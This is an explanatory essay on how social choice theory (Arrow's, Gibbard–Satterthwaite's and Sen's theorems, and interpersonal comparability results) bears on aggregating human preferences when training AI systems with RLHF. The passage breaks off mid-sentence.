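# What an AI Needs to Know Beyond Preference Rankings to Aggregate Human Values

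## What do rankings record, and what do the two impossibility theorems say about them?

Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision or ranking. Its classic subject is voting, but the same problem arises for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that serves many people, because they want different things and the system has to settle on one way to behave. Most such systems learn what people want from rankings or from choices between two options. Two theorems limit how this information can be combined. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the first around 1950, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the second in the 1970s.

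### Rankings, profiles and the Condorcet cycle

A ranking orders options from better to worse, possibly with ties. Formally, it is a relation, "at least as good as", that is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any options x and y, the person holds x at least as good as y, y at least as good as x, or both (a tie). Transitive means that if the person holds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, they also hold x at least as good as z. A ranking contains only ordinal information, so it records which options a person prefers but not how strongly.

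A profile lists the ranking of every person in the group. A social ranking is a single ranking for the whole group. "Social welfare function" is Arrow's term for a rule that turns profiles into social rankings.

Majority voting looks like the obvious rule. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that it can break down with only three people and three options:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
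|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C. If the group's preferences were transitive, it would therefore prefer A to C, but persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preference is cyclic even though each person's ranking is consistent, so whichever option the group picks, two of its three members would prefer another one.

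### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his contemporaries looked for faults in particular voting rules. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow instead wrote down conditions that any acceptable rule should meet and asked which rules meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the now standard version, which has five conditions.

*Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to give a result for every possible profile. Three people can each rank three options in 13 ways, counting ties, so the rule must handle 2,197 profiles. Arrow imposed this condition because a designer picks the rule before finding out what people prefer. If the designer knows something about those preferences in advance, the condition can be too strong. For example, if selfish people are dividing a pie, the rule doesn't need to cover profiles in which some of them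 want a smaller slice.

The second condition requires a *complete and transitive social ranking*, never a cycle. Together with unrestricted domain, this rules out majority voting on pairs.

*Weak Pareto* requires the social ranking to put x above y whenever everyone strictly prefers x to y. *Non-dictatorship* rules out anyone whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

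The last condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, has caused the most argument. It requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Arrow defended it with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after the polls close. He reasoned that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate.

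The Borda count fails this test. It awards each option points for its place on each person's list and adds them up. In Arrow's example, three people rank four candidates, and the four places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Persons 1 and 2 rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and person 3 ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, against 8 for z. Removing y, whom all three people place below x, leaves three places worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and x and z then tie at 7.

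A candidate's death changes the list of options, while the condition compares two profiles over the same list. For that reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats Arrow's example as not illustrating the condition. But the Borda count fails the condition as stated too. If all four candidates remain, but persons 1 and 2 change their lists to x, z, y, w and person 3 changes to z, w, y, x, then z now beats x by 10 points to 9, even though everyone ranks x and z in the same order as before.

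Arrow's theorem is that, with more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Arrow gave the proof for two people and three options, and a streamlined version of it shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose that person 1 prefers x to y, person 2 prefers y to x, and the rule ranks x above y. By independence, it must do so in every profile where they disagree in this way, wherever they rank z. Now take a profile in which person 1 ranks x first, y second and z third, while person 2 ranks y first and orders x and z in any way. The group ranks x above y, as just shown, and y above z because both people do, so by transitivity it ranks x above z. Since this holds however person 2 orders x and z, independence implies that the group ranks x above z whenever person 1 does. Similar arguments extend this result to every other pair, so person 1 is a dictator.

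The rule might instead declare a tie whenever the two people disagree. Suppose person 1 ranks x, y, z and person 2 ranks z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so the rule puts x above y. They disagree about y and z, so those two tie, which means x must also be above z. But they disagree about x and z too, so the rule must declare those tied, which is a contradiction. The result also holds for larger groups, though the proof is longer.

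The conditions are value judgments, as Arrow acknowledged, and one can reject any of them. Most of the later work on rankings gives up some of independence. According to Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, this is the general lesson of the literature that followed Arrow: a rule that works from rankings alone, and that avoids dictators, ruling cliques and people with vetoes, has to let preferences about third options count. Many rules do this, and they disagree with one another. The same paper gives an example with 23 voters:

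| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time by majority vote. Here the majorities form a cycle, so the method discards the narrowest victory (A over B, by one vote), and B wins. Three respectable rules thus pick three different winners from the same rankings, and the rankings don't determine which rule to use.

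Arrow could also have dropped his assumption about what the input contains. Roberts (2006) points out in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that Arrow's profiles contain no intensity of preference and no comparison of one person's utility level with another's, where utility is a number for how good an option is for someone. Arrow left these out deliberately. He thought that even if we could measure how strongly each person feels, we couldn't say how much stronger one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference.

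### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as given. Gibbard and Satterthwaite asked whether people have reason to report their true rankings. Their theorem covers rules that collect a ranked ballot from each person and pick a single winner. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no one can gain by reporting a false ranking, whatever the others report. They proved that if at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which the winner is always the same person's favorite among the options that can win.

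Suppose a Borda count gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points to the four places in each ranking. Person 1 ranks the options A, B, C, D, and persons 2 and 3 both rank them C, B, D, A. If everyone votes honestly, C wins with 7 points and B comes second with 6. But person 1 prefers B to C, and can make B win by reporting B, A, D, C instead, which raises B to 7 points and lowers C to 6.

Arrow's theorem requires a full social ranking that has no cycles and satisfies independence, but it does not address whether people report their preferences honestly. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem requires only a winner and does not assume independence. The two are still closely related. A strategy-proof rule can be used to build a social ranking by moving each pair of options to the top of everyone's list and checking which one wins. That ranking satisfies independence, so Arrow's theorem implies that there is a dictator.

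With only two options, neither problem arises, because majority voting cannot cycle and a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. Restricting what people may prefer can also help. If the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite point, choosing the median favorite is strategy-proof. But an AI that answers open-ended questions has far more than two possible outputs, and they rarely fall along a line. Collecting more information than rankings does not automatically prevent dishonest voting, because Gibbard's theorem applies to ballots of any form.

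### How AI training turns choices into a vote

The standard way to fit a language model to human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the scores predict these picks. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

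The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, the probability that an annotator picks a is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks most probable.

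The formula supposes one underlying standard of quality that annotators perceive with some noise. On questions of fact or clarity that may be close to the truth. Where annotators hold different values, their conflicting picks are not errors, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that fitting a single reward then amounts to aggregating preferences. They also identify the rule. Define the Borda score of a response as the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative from the pool of responses:

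$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\,P(y \succ z)\,]$$

Here z is the random alternative and P is the actual share of annotators who prefer y. Apart from a change of scale, the expression equals the score that the voting rule computes from points. If comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can assign any score to each response independently of the others, the fitted scores rank the responses exactly as their Borda scores do.

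The reason is short. At the best fit, no small change to the score of y can improve the predictions, and this happens only when the predicted average win rate of y equals its actual average win rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right] = \mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

The left side increases with r(y), so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

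The equation goes back to 1929, when the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used it to rank players in tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the result to RLHF. A later review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), cites it as an established example of a training objective that acts as a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

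Both impossibility theorems apply to the idealized system. Its scores are numbers, so the ranking they produce cannot cycle. It also respects unanimous preferences, and no annotator is a dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence. Halpern and colleagues describe how this can happen in practice. A language model often generates many paraphrases of one answer, and adding them to the pool can shift the scores of other responses even though no annotator has changed their mind. In line with the second theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters do under the Borda count.

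Real systems depart from this ideal, sometimes for the worse. Many developers replace split judgments with the majority's pick before fitting. The reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule rather than the Borda rule. Reward models also have to generalize, so the score of one response constrains the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues report that in a simple linear version of such a model, the fitted reward can rank response A below response B even though every annotator prefers A. The Borda result is best read as describing what the method would do with enough data and model capacity.

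### Same rankings, different best options

More data of the same type would not repair one further defect. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations and two options. Option A is worth 0 to everyone. Half of each population likes option B better than A and the other half likes it less, but by different amounts:

| | Value of B to one half | Value of B to the other half | Average value of B | Better option on average |
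|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | +3 | −1 | +1 | B |
| Second population | +1 | −3 | −1 | A |

In both populations, half the people rank B above A and half rank A above B. The choice data are therefore identical, so any method that uses only these data must give the same answer for both populations. If the aim is the highest average value, that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

The same paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. For the minority, that information may determine whether they can afford college. Mild irritation and urgent need count equally in pairwise choices, so training pushes the chatbot to mention the grant less.

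A second example from the paper shows that the fitted reward can also override a majority. Option A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and a 60% majority prefers it to each of the others. Yet B has a higher Borda score than A (0.60 against 0.57), because 90% of people prefer B to C and only 60% prefer A to C. The fitted reward would therefore rank B first.

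In these examples people always pick the option they value more. Real people waver when two options are close, so how often they pick each one partly reflects how strongly they feel. But Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can pick with the same frequencies and still differ in total value, unless the probability of a pick rises linearly with the difference in value. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that even two people who agree on the better response to every prompt can want different models, because they weigh the prompts differently.

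The values in these examples contain two kinds of information that no ranking has. The first is strength of preference, which is how much more a person prefers one option to another. Cardinal utility expresses this by assigning numbers to one person's options. The sizes of the differences between these numbers are meaningful, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The second kind is interpersonal comparison, which relates one person's utility level or gain to another's. The averages above depend on it because they treat a gain of 3 as the same amount for everyone. Capabilities are a different type of fact, about what people could really do and be if they chose to, such as being well nourished or going to college, regardless of what they prefer.

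## Does knowing how strongly each person prefers things escape Arrow's theorem?

Arrow allowed only rankings as input, so an obvious response to his theorem is to add strength of preference. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen let each person's utilities express this strength, kept Arrow's other conditions, and proved that the impossibility remains. The reason lies in what a measurement of strength contains when it covers only one person.

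### Measuring strength of preference with lotteries

People have no obvious unit for reporting how strongly they prefer something. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to measure strength of preference indirectly, from choices under risk. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and must choose between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. If p is close to 1 they will take the lottery, and if it is close to 0 they will take B. At some probability in between they are indifferent. On a utility scale where u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, u(B) equals that probability. If they are indifferent at 0.8, the step from C up to B is four times as large as the step from B up to A.

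This works if the person's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions. They are complete and transitive. They are continuous, which means that some probability always balances a better option against a worse one, as in the example. And if the person prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with a third lottery in the same proportions does not change that preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a person always chooses as if maximizing expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

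$$EU = \sum_k p_k\,u(x_k)$$

The values 1 and 0 for A and C were arbitrary. Replacing u with a·u + b, where a is positive, turns every expected utility EU into a·EU + b, so all choices stay the same. No other replacement preserves every choice, so the utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. With a = 10 and b = 5, the utilities 1, 0.8 and 0 become 15, 13 and 5, and the gap between C and B is still four times the gap between B and A.

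These numbers also reflect attitudes to risk. A cautious person may demand a high probability of A before giving up B for a gamble between A and C, even if B feels only halfway between them. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether such utilities measure welfare. Sen's theorem applies either way, because it covers cardinal utilities however one obtains them.

### Telling a rule which facts it may use

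Sen replaced Arrow's social welfare function with the social welfare functional, a rule F that takes a profile of utility functions, one for each person, and returns a social ranking. Because the utility numbers depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale, Sen also had to specify which facts about utilities the rule may use. These facts are the rule's informational basis. Roberts describes it as a division of all possible profiles into groups. Profiles in the same group contain the same usable facts, so the rule must give them the same social ranking.

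The usual way to define the groups is to list the rescalings that must leave the ranking unchanged. Arrow's own informational basis is *ordinal non-comparability*:

$$F(u_1,\dots,u_n) = F(\varphi_1(u_1),\dots,\varphi_n(u_n)) \quad \text{for all strictly increasing } \varphi_i$$

One may stretch or squeeze each person's utilities in any way that preserves their order, and differently for each person, which leaves only the rankings unchanged.

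*Cardinal non-comparability* permits fewer rescalings and so preserves more facts:

$$F(u_1,\dots,u_n) = F(a_1u_1+b_1,\dots,a_nu_n+b_n) \quad \text{for all } a_i>0 \text{ and all } b_i$$

Each person's utilities now have their own zero and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that a statement about welfare is meaningful on a given informational basis if every permitted rescaling preserves it. "Person 1's preference for x over y is four times as strong as their preference for y over z" is therefore meaningful, but "Person 1 gains more from x than person 2 loses" is not, because multiplying person 2's utilities by 1,000 can reverse it. Adding up utilities therefore violates cardinal non-comparability.

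Independence of irrelevant alternatives also needs restating. It now requires the social ranking of x and y to depend only on people's utility numbers for x and y. This is weaker than Arrow's version because it lets a rule consider how far apart x and y are for each person. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, notes that with an unrestricted domain, Arrow's condition is equivalent to the restated one combined with ordinal non-comparability.

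### Sen's theorem and its proof

Sen proved that with at least three options, no social welfare functional that produces a complete and transitive social ranking can satisfy all of unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence, non-dictatorship and cardinal non-comparability.

The proof reduces the problem to Arrow's. Take two options x and y, and two profiles u and v in which each person orders x and y the same way. The strengths may differ as much as one likes. For each person i who is not indifferent between x and y, choose

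$$a_i = \frac{v_i(x)-v_i(y)}{u_i(x)-u_i(y)}, \qquad b_i = v_i(x) - a_i\,u_i(x)$$

The numerator and denominator have the same sign, so a_i is positive and the rescaling is permitted. For someone indifferent, a_i = 1 works. The rescaled utilities a_i u_i + b_i equal v_i at both x and y.

Rescaling everyone's utilities in u this way produces a third profile, w, which the rule must also rank because its domain is unrestricted. By cardinal non-comparability, the rule gives w the same social ranking as u. Everyone's numbers for x and y are the same in w and v, so by independence the rule ranks x and y the same way in both. It therefore ranks x and y the same way in u and v. This means the social ranking of x and y depends only on the order in which each person placed them, so Arrow's theorem applies and the rule has a dictator.

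In the previous section's two populations, everyone valued A at 0, while the two halves valued B at +3 and −1 in the first population and at +1 and −3 in the second. Rescaling turns the first population into the second if we divide the first half's utilities by 3 and multiply the other half's by 3. The rule must therefore rank A and B the same way in both, just as it would if it used only rankings. Rescaling also changes the utilities of any third option, but independence makes that change irrelevant.

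Sen concluded that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", meaning that knowing how strongly each person prefers things does not seem to be enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Roberts explains that without comparisons between people, the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same person's other preferences. That comparison involves at least three options, but Arrow's independence condition requires a rule to rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two.

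### Is the rescaling legitimate?

One can question how the proof treats utility numbers. If a person's utilities fall by half, the unit of measurement may have changed or the person may really be worse off, and the profile doesn't show which. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, illustrate the problem with two people whose utilities share a scale. Option x gives them 40 and 70, and option y gives them 50 each. A rule might choose x for its higher total. Suppose everyone's welfare then halves, so that x gives 20 and 35 and y gives 25 each. The rule might now choose y, because it puts the worst off first whenever someone falls below a threshold. But if the unit also halves, the numbers return to their old values, and independence forces the rule back to x, even though people are just as badly off as they were before the unit changed.

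Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, argues that invariance conditions restrict how a rule may respond to real changes in well-being, and that the arbitrariness of units does not justify this restriction. The argument is a good reason not to treat the conditions as self-evident. It gives less practical help, because a rule that responds to real changes in each person's well-being must still weigh one person's change against another's, and without comparisons between people any weights would be arbitrary.

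The proof also needs both free numbers, a_i and b_i, because it has to match two utilities at once. Baccelli points out that the proof fails if each person's utilities have a true zero and only the unit is arbitrary. If all utilities are positive, a rule can then rank options by the product of everyone's utilities. Suppose x gives two people 4 and 3, and y gives them 2 and 5. The products are 12 and 10, so x wins. Measuring person 2's utilities in units a tenth the size multiplies both products by 10, so x still wins. Apart from the restriction to positive utilities, the rule meets all of Arrow's conditions. But its results depend heavily on where the zeros lie. If person 1's zero were ten units lower, that person's utilities would be 14 and 12, the products would be 42 and 60, and y would win. Choices among lotteries don't reveal such a zero, so this exception doesn't apply to von Neumann–Morgenstern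 utilities.

### Giving up independence

That leaves independence, which Arrow's arguments support only weakly. In 1963 he added that society can observe people's preferences among the options it can choose from, but not their preferences about impossible ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on his theorem reports Gerry Mackie's objection that people have equivocated about what "irrelevant" means, and illustrates it with the 2000 US presidential election. The voters' collective preference between Al Gore and George W. Bush should not depend on their opinion of Abraham Lincoln. But independence also excludes their opinion of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and preferences about him were as observable as any others.

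The same entry describes an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey in which third options matter for fairness. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. One test of fairness is whether either would prefer the other's basket. A rule that uses this test needs information about how they rank the allocation with the baskets swapped, which is a third option even when the choice is between the present allocation and another.

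A rule that gives up independence can use strength of preference. Range-normalized sums, also known as relative utilitarianism, rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, and then add them up:

$$S(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x)-\min_z u_i(z)}{\max_z u_i(z)-\min_z u_i(z)}$$

Changing anyone's zero or unit leaves the fractions as they were, so the rule satisfies cardinal non-comparability. Consider two people with these utilities:

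| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Normalized total | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Option y wins. If person 1 valued y at only 2, both rankings would stay the same, but y would total 0.7 and lose, so the rule does respond to strength of preference. Suppose instead that person 1's value for y stays as it is in the table, but they value z at 5 rather than 0. Their range shrinks, y drops from 0.6 to 0.2 on their normalized scale, and its total again falls to 0.7. Option x now beats y, although nobody's values for x or y have changed.

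The Nash product, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, uses a fixed reference option d, such as the status quo, and multiplies people's gains over it:

$$N(x) = \prod_i \bigl(u_i(x)-u_i(d)\bigr)$$

The rule multiplies together each person's utility gain over d. Shifting the zero of someone's utility scale leaves their gains unchanged, and changing its unit multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so neither affects the ranking. But the ranking of x and y depends on utilities at d, which violates independence. The rule also makes sense only for options that leave nobody worse off than d, since two losses would multiply to a positive number.

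Dropping independence lets the list of options affect the result. Adding exact copies of an answer can change the results of the Borda count and fitted reward models, as the previous section described, but it doesn't affect range-normalized sums because nobody's best or worst option changes. However, adding one answer that some people detest can change the result, because it widens those people's ranges and so reduces the weight of their preferences among the other answers.

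With only two options, moreover, each person's favorite scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the sum becomes a majority vote. If a chatbot can only mention the Pell Grant or leave it out, a wealthy student's mild irritation counts as much as a poor student's need, however carefully someone has measured their utilities. Without independence, a voting procedure can construct comparisons between people as a by-product, but d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, doubt that the resulting ranking is suitable for judging what is good for society.

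### Does dropping independence avoid comparing people?

Baccelli disputes the view, held by many social choice theorists, that the Borda count and range-normalized sums prove one can escape Arrow's theorem without comparing people. In the table, y stands 60% of the way from worst to best for person 1 and 50% of the way for person 2. These percentages are ratios of utility differences, so changing the zero or unit of either person's scale doesn't affect them, and one can compare them across people. The range-normalized sum makes this kind of comparison when it ranks y above x, because person 2's gain of 0.5 of their range outweighs person 1's loss of 0.4 of theirs.

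Independence normally rules out comparisons based on each person's best and worst options, because those options usually lie outside the pair being ranked. Baccelli shows that relaxing it slightly is enough. Range-normalized sums satisfy a version in which the ranking of x and y can depend only on each person's utilities for x and y and the gap in utility between their best and worst options. The Borda count satisfies a version in which it can depend only on how each person ranks x and y and how many options they place between them. The Borda count compares positions in people's rankings, which Baccelli classes as personal data other than welfare.

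Baccelli concludes from this that any rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator must compare people's welfare or something else about them. The general argument assumes that a rule first converts everyone's utilities to a standard form by the same method, as most known rules do.

Fleurbaey and the economist Peter Hammond had already considered the claim that social choice requires comparisons of *something*, and suggested that it may not be very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli answers that the claim identifies what the two main escapes from Arrow's theorem have in common, which is that both let a rule use information about people that Arrow's conditions together exclude. An AI designer who normalizes everyone's utilities is therefore deciding how much each person counts, even if the designer only meant to tidy up the data. Baccelli's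 argument leaves open whether one person's full range of utility really matters as much as another's.

### Is score voting exempt?

In score voting, also called range voting, people rate each option on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the options are ranked by their totals. Its advocates often present it as exempt from Arrow's theorem. One of their web pages, *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, is subtitled with a question about how range voting can "accomplish the impossible".

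Formally, knowing how strongly each person prefers things does escape Arrow's theorem. The theorem covers rules that take rankings, and a rule that adds up scores satisfies Arrow's conditions once they are restated for scores. The ranking of x and y depends only on the scores for x and y, the overall ranking cannot cycle, and no voter is a dictator. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that letting voters sort candidates into classes such as good and bad "changes the nature of voting".

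But adding scores treats a point from one voter as equal to a point from another. Suppose person 1 gives x 8 points and y 4, while person 2 gives x 5 and y 8. Then x wins by 13 to 12. If person 1 has the same preferences but uses a narrower range of scores, giving x 6 and y 4, y wins by 12 to 11. If scores measure only the relative strength of each person's own preferences, person 1's two ballots contain the same information, so changing the winner violates cardinal non-comparability. Voters might instead standardize their scores by giving their favorite option 10 and their least favorite 0. Score voting then becomes a range-normalized sum, and independence fails because a new option can change the scores of the old ones.

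Ranking options by their median grade requires that "good" mean the same to everyone, though it does not require equal points. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed the best-known system of this type, insist on a common language of grades and expect people to converge on one over time. Morreau's *Grading in Groups* shows that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. An AI developer who replaces pairwise choices with averaged ratings from 1 to 10 therefore escapes Arrow's theorem only by assuming that the raters' points are comparable.

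## Which comparisons between people make aggregation possible, and which rules do they allow?

Treating one person's points as equal to another's is only one way to compare people. There are several others, and each one permits different rules. Take two people, Ann and Ben, with these utilities:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 |
| Sum | 11 | 9 |
| Minimum | 2 | 4 |

The sum favors x, and the minimum, which counts only the worse-off person, favors y. Both results depend on how Ben's scale lines up with Ann's. Doubling Ben's numbers to 4 and 10 makes the sum favor y by 14 to 13. Adding 10 to Ben's original numbers makes them 12 and 15, so Ann is worse off under both options and the minimum favors x by 9 to 4. The sum still favors x, because both totals rise equally. A planner who adds up utilities therefore needs a common unit, while a planner who uses the minimum needs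 to know who is worse off.

### Four types of comparability

Under cardinal non-comparability, each person's scale can change separately. Comparability ties the scales together, so fewer rescalings remain and a rule may use more facts. Here u_i is person i's utility function, and the number a is always positive:

| Type | Rescalings that must leave the social ranking unchanged | A statement that becomes meaningful |
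|---|---|---|
| Unit comparability | a·u_i + b_i, with the same a for everyone | Ann gains more from x than Ben loses |
| Level comparability | φ(u_i), with the same increasing φ for everyone | Ben with x is worse off than Ann with y |
| Full comparability | a·u_i + b, with the same a and b for everyone | Ann and Ben are further apart with x than with y |
| Ratio-scale comparability | a·u_i, with the same a for everyone | With x, Ann is 4.5 times as well off as Ben |

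Unit comparability gives everyone the same unit but leaves each person's zero arbitrary. We can then say that Ann's gain of 5 from x exceeds Ben's loss of 3, but not which of them is worse off. Level comparability preserves only the order of the four numbers in the example (2, 4, 5 and 9). Replacing the 9 with a 6 keeps that order but gives y the larger sum, 9 to 8, so level comparability doesn't justify adding up people's numbers. Neither type includes the other, and full comparability combines them.

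Ratio-scale comparability also requires a meaningful zero. Roberts interprets this zero as an independent norm, which could help decide, for example, whether a larger population is better because the additional people would live above the norm. Roberts also observes that people understand "A is better off than B" more easily than "A is three times as well off as B".

### Comparing gains leads to utilitarianism

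d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that unit comparability leads to utilitarianism, the rule that ranks options by total utility. They kept unrestricted domain and independence, and added two conditions. *Strong Pareto* ranks x above y if x is better for someone and worse for nobody, and ties them if everyone is equally well off with both. *Anonymity* requires the ranking to stay the same when people swap utility functions, so names don't matter.

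Independence and strong Pareto together imply that a rule can rank options using only the utilities they give people. Philosophers call this view welfarism. One can therefore write x as (9, 2) and y as (4, 5), with Ann's utility first, and compare the pairs directly.

Ann and Ben's case shows how the proof works. An imaginary option that gives Ann 6 and Ben 5 has the same total as x. Each person's zero is arbitrary, so we can subtract 6 from Ann's numbers and 2 from Ben's without changing the ranking. Option x becomes (3, 0) and the imaginary option becomes (0, 3). These differ only in who gets the 3, so anonymity makes them equally good, which means that (9, 2) and (6, 5) are equally good too. By strong Pareto, (6, 5) is better than y, which is (4, 5), so x is better than y. The same steps apply to any two options, and in larger groups we repeat them for two people at a time.

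Without anonymity, as Roberts reports, the possible rules are weighted sums:

$$W(x) = \sum_i \gamma_i\,u_i(x)$$

No weight may be negative, and at least two must be positive so that no one is a dictator. If two options have equal weighted sums, the choice between them may depend on other facts. Giving Ben twice Ann's weight makes y win by 14 to 13, just as doubling Ben's scale did, so equal weights have no definite meaning until someone has chosen the common unit.

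Many philosophers object to utilitarianism because it ranks outcomes by total utility, regardless of how that utility is distributed. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that this follows from unit comparability, which doesn't let us identify who is worse off, so a rule based on it can't give them priority. Utilitarianism may still favor equal incomes. If an extra dollar adds less utility the richer a person is, and people are identical apart from their incomes, then splitting income equally gives the highest total utility.

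Unit comparability also requires knowing the relative sizes of people's gains and losses, not just which are larger. Suppose that in moving from y to x, Ann gains 5, Ben loses 3 and Cara loses 1. The total rises by 1. If Cara lost 2.5 instead, the total would fall by 0.5, though the order of the three amounts would be the same. Roberts proves that if a rule may use only the order of people's gains and losses between the two options it is ranking, it must count exactly two people equally and ignore everyone else. Comparisons with further options can supply the missing amounts. If moving from y to some option z would benefit Ben by exactly as much as Cara loses, an AI can measure Cara's loss on Ben's scale and add it to his. Unit comparability assumes that such comparisons have already turned the order into numbers. An AI that asks only which of two people cares more about a choice would not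 have enough information to add up utilities.

### Comparing levels leads to the worst-off

With level comparability alone, a rule can use only the order of the levels, in which Ben with x is lowest, followed by Ann with y, Ben with y, and Ann with x. It must rank x and y the same way in every case with this order, whatever the size of the gaps. These cases can't all be ties, because (9, 2) would then tie with both (4, 5) and (5, 6), although (5, 6) is better for both people than (4, 5). The rule must therefore always choose the option with the higher minimum, or always the one with the higher maximum.

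Larger groups allow more positions. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives the general result for rules that satisfy anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity (small changes in utilities never cause large changes in the ranking). Such a rule must rank options by the utility of whoever occupies one fixed position, such as the worst-off, the median or the best-off. This dictatorial position takes the place of Arrow's dictator. Roberts credits the result to Gevers, and credits Peter Hammond and Steven Strasnick with the step that selects the worst-off position. They required a rule to give people with lower utility at least as much weight as people with higher utility. This requirement leads to maximin, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which chooses the option where the worst-off person has the highest utility.

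Maximin considers only the worst-off person's utility, so it can miss gains to everyone else. Suppose Cara has a utility of 1 under both x and y and is the worst-off person in each. Maximin then ranks the two options equally, however much better off Ann and Ben are under one of them. Leximin avoids this by comparing the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if they tie, and so on. Here the worst-off tie at 1, and the second worst-off person has 2 under x and 4 under y, so leximin picks y.

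d'Aspremont and Gevers characterized leximin too. They added *separability*, which requires a rule to ignore the utility levels of people who are indifferent among all the options, as Cara is. With level comparability, independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, this leaves only leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which starts from the best-off. A minimal equity condition rules out leximax. Utilitarianism also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so the two rules meet the same conditions and differ only in their informational basis. Two planners who share all those principles will therefore favor opposite options for Ann and Ben if one can compare only gains and the other only levels.

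One drawback of leximin is that it follows the worst-off person's preference even if that person gains very little and everyone else has the opposite preference. Another is that it violates continuity. It ranks (9, 2) above (5, 2), but lowering Ben's utility in the first option to 1.99 reverses the ranking. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that in automated systems with noisy measurements, a discontinuous rule can switch between options that differ greatly in social value.

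### Comparing both, and why Roberts finds it restrictive

d'Aspremont and Gevers ended by asking which other rules are possible if a planner can compare both gains and levels. Gevers and Robert Deschamps answered a year later that there are hardly any. As Blackorby and Bossert report, if there are at least three people and all the other conditions hold, the rule is either leximin or agrees with utilitarianism whenever total utilities differ. Replacing minimal equity with continuity leaves only utilitarianism.

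Giving up separability permits compromises. Hall and colleagues present a result that Roberts proved in 1980. Under full comparability, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto, independence and continuity ranks options by

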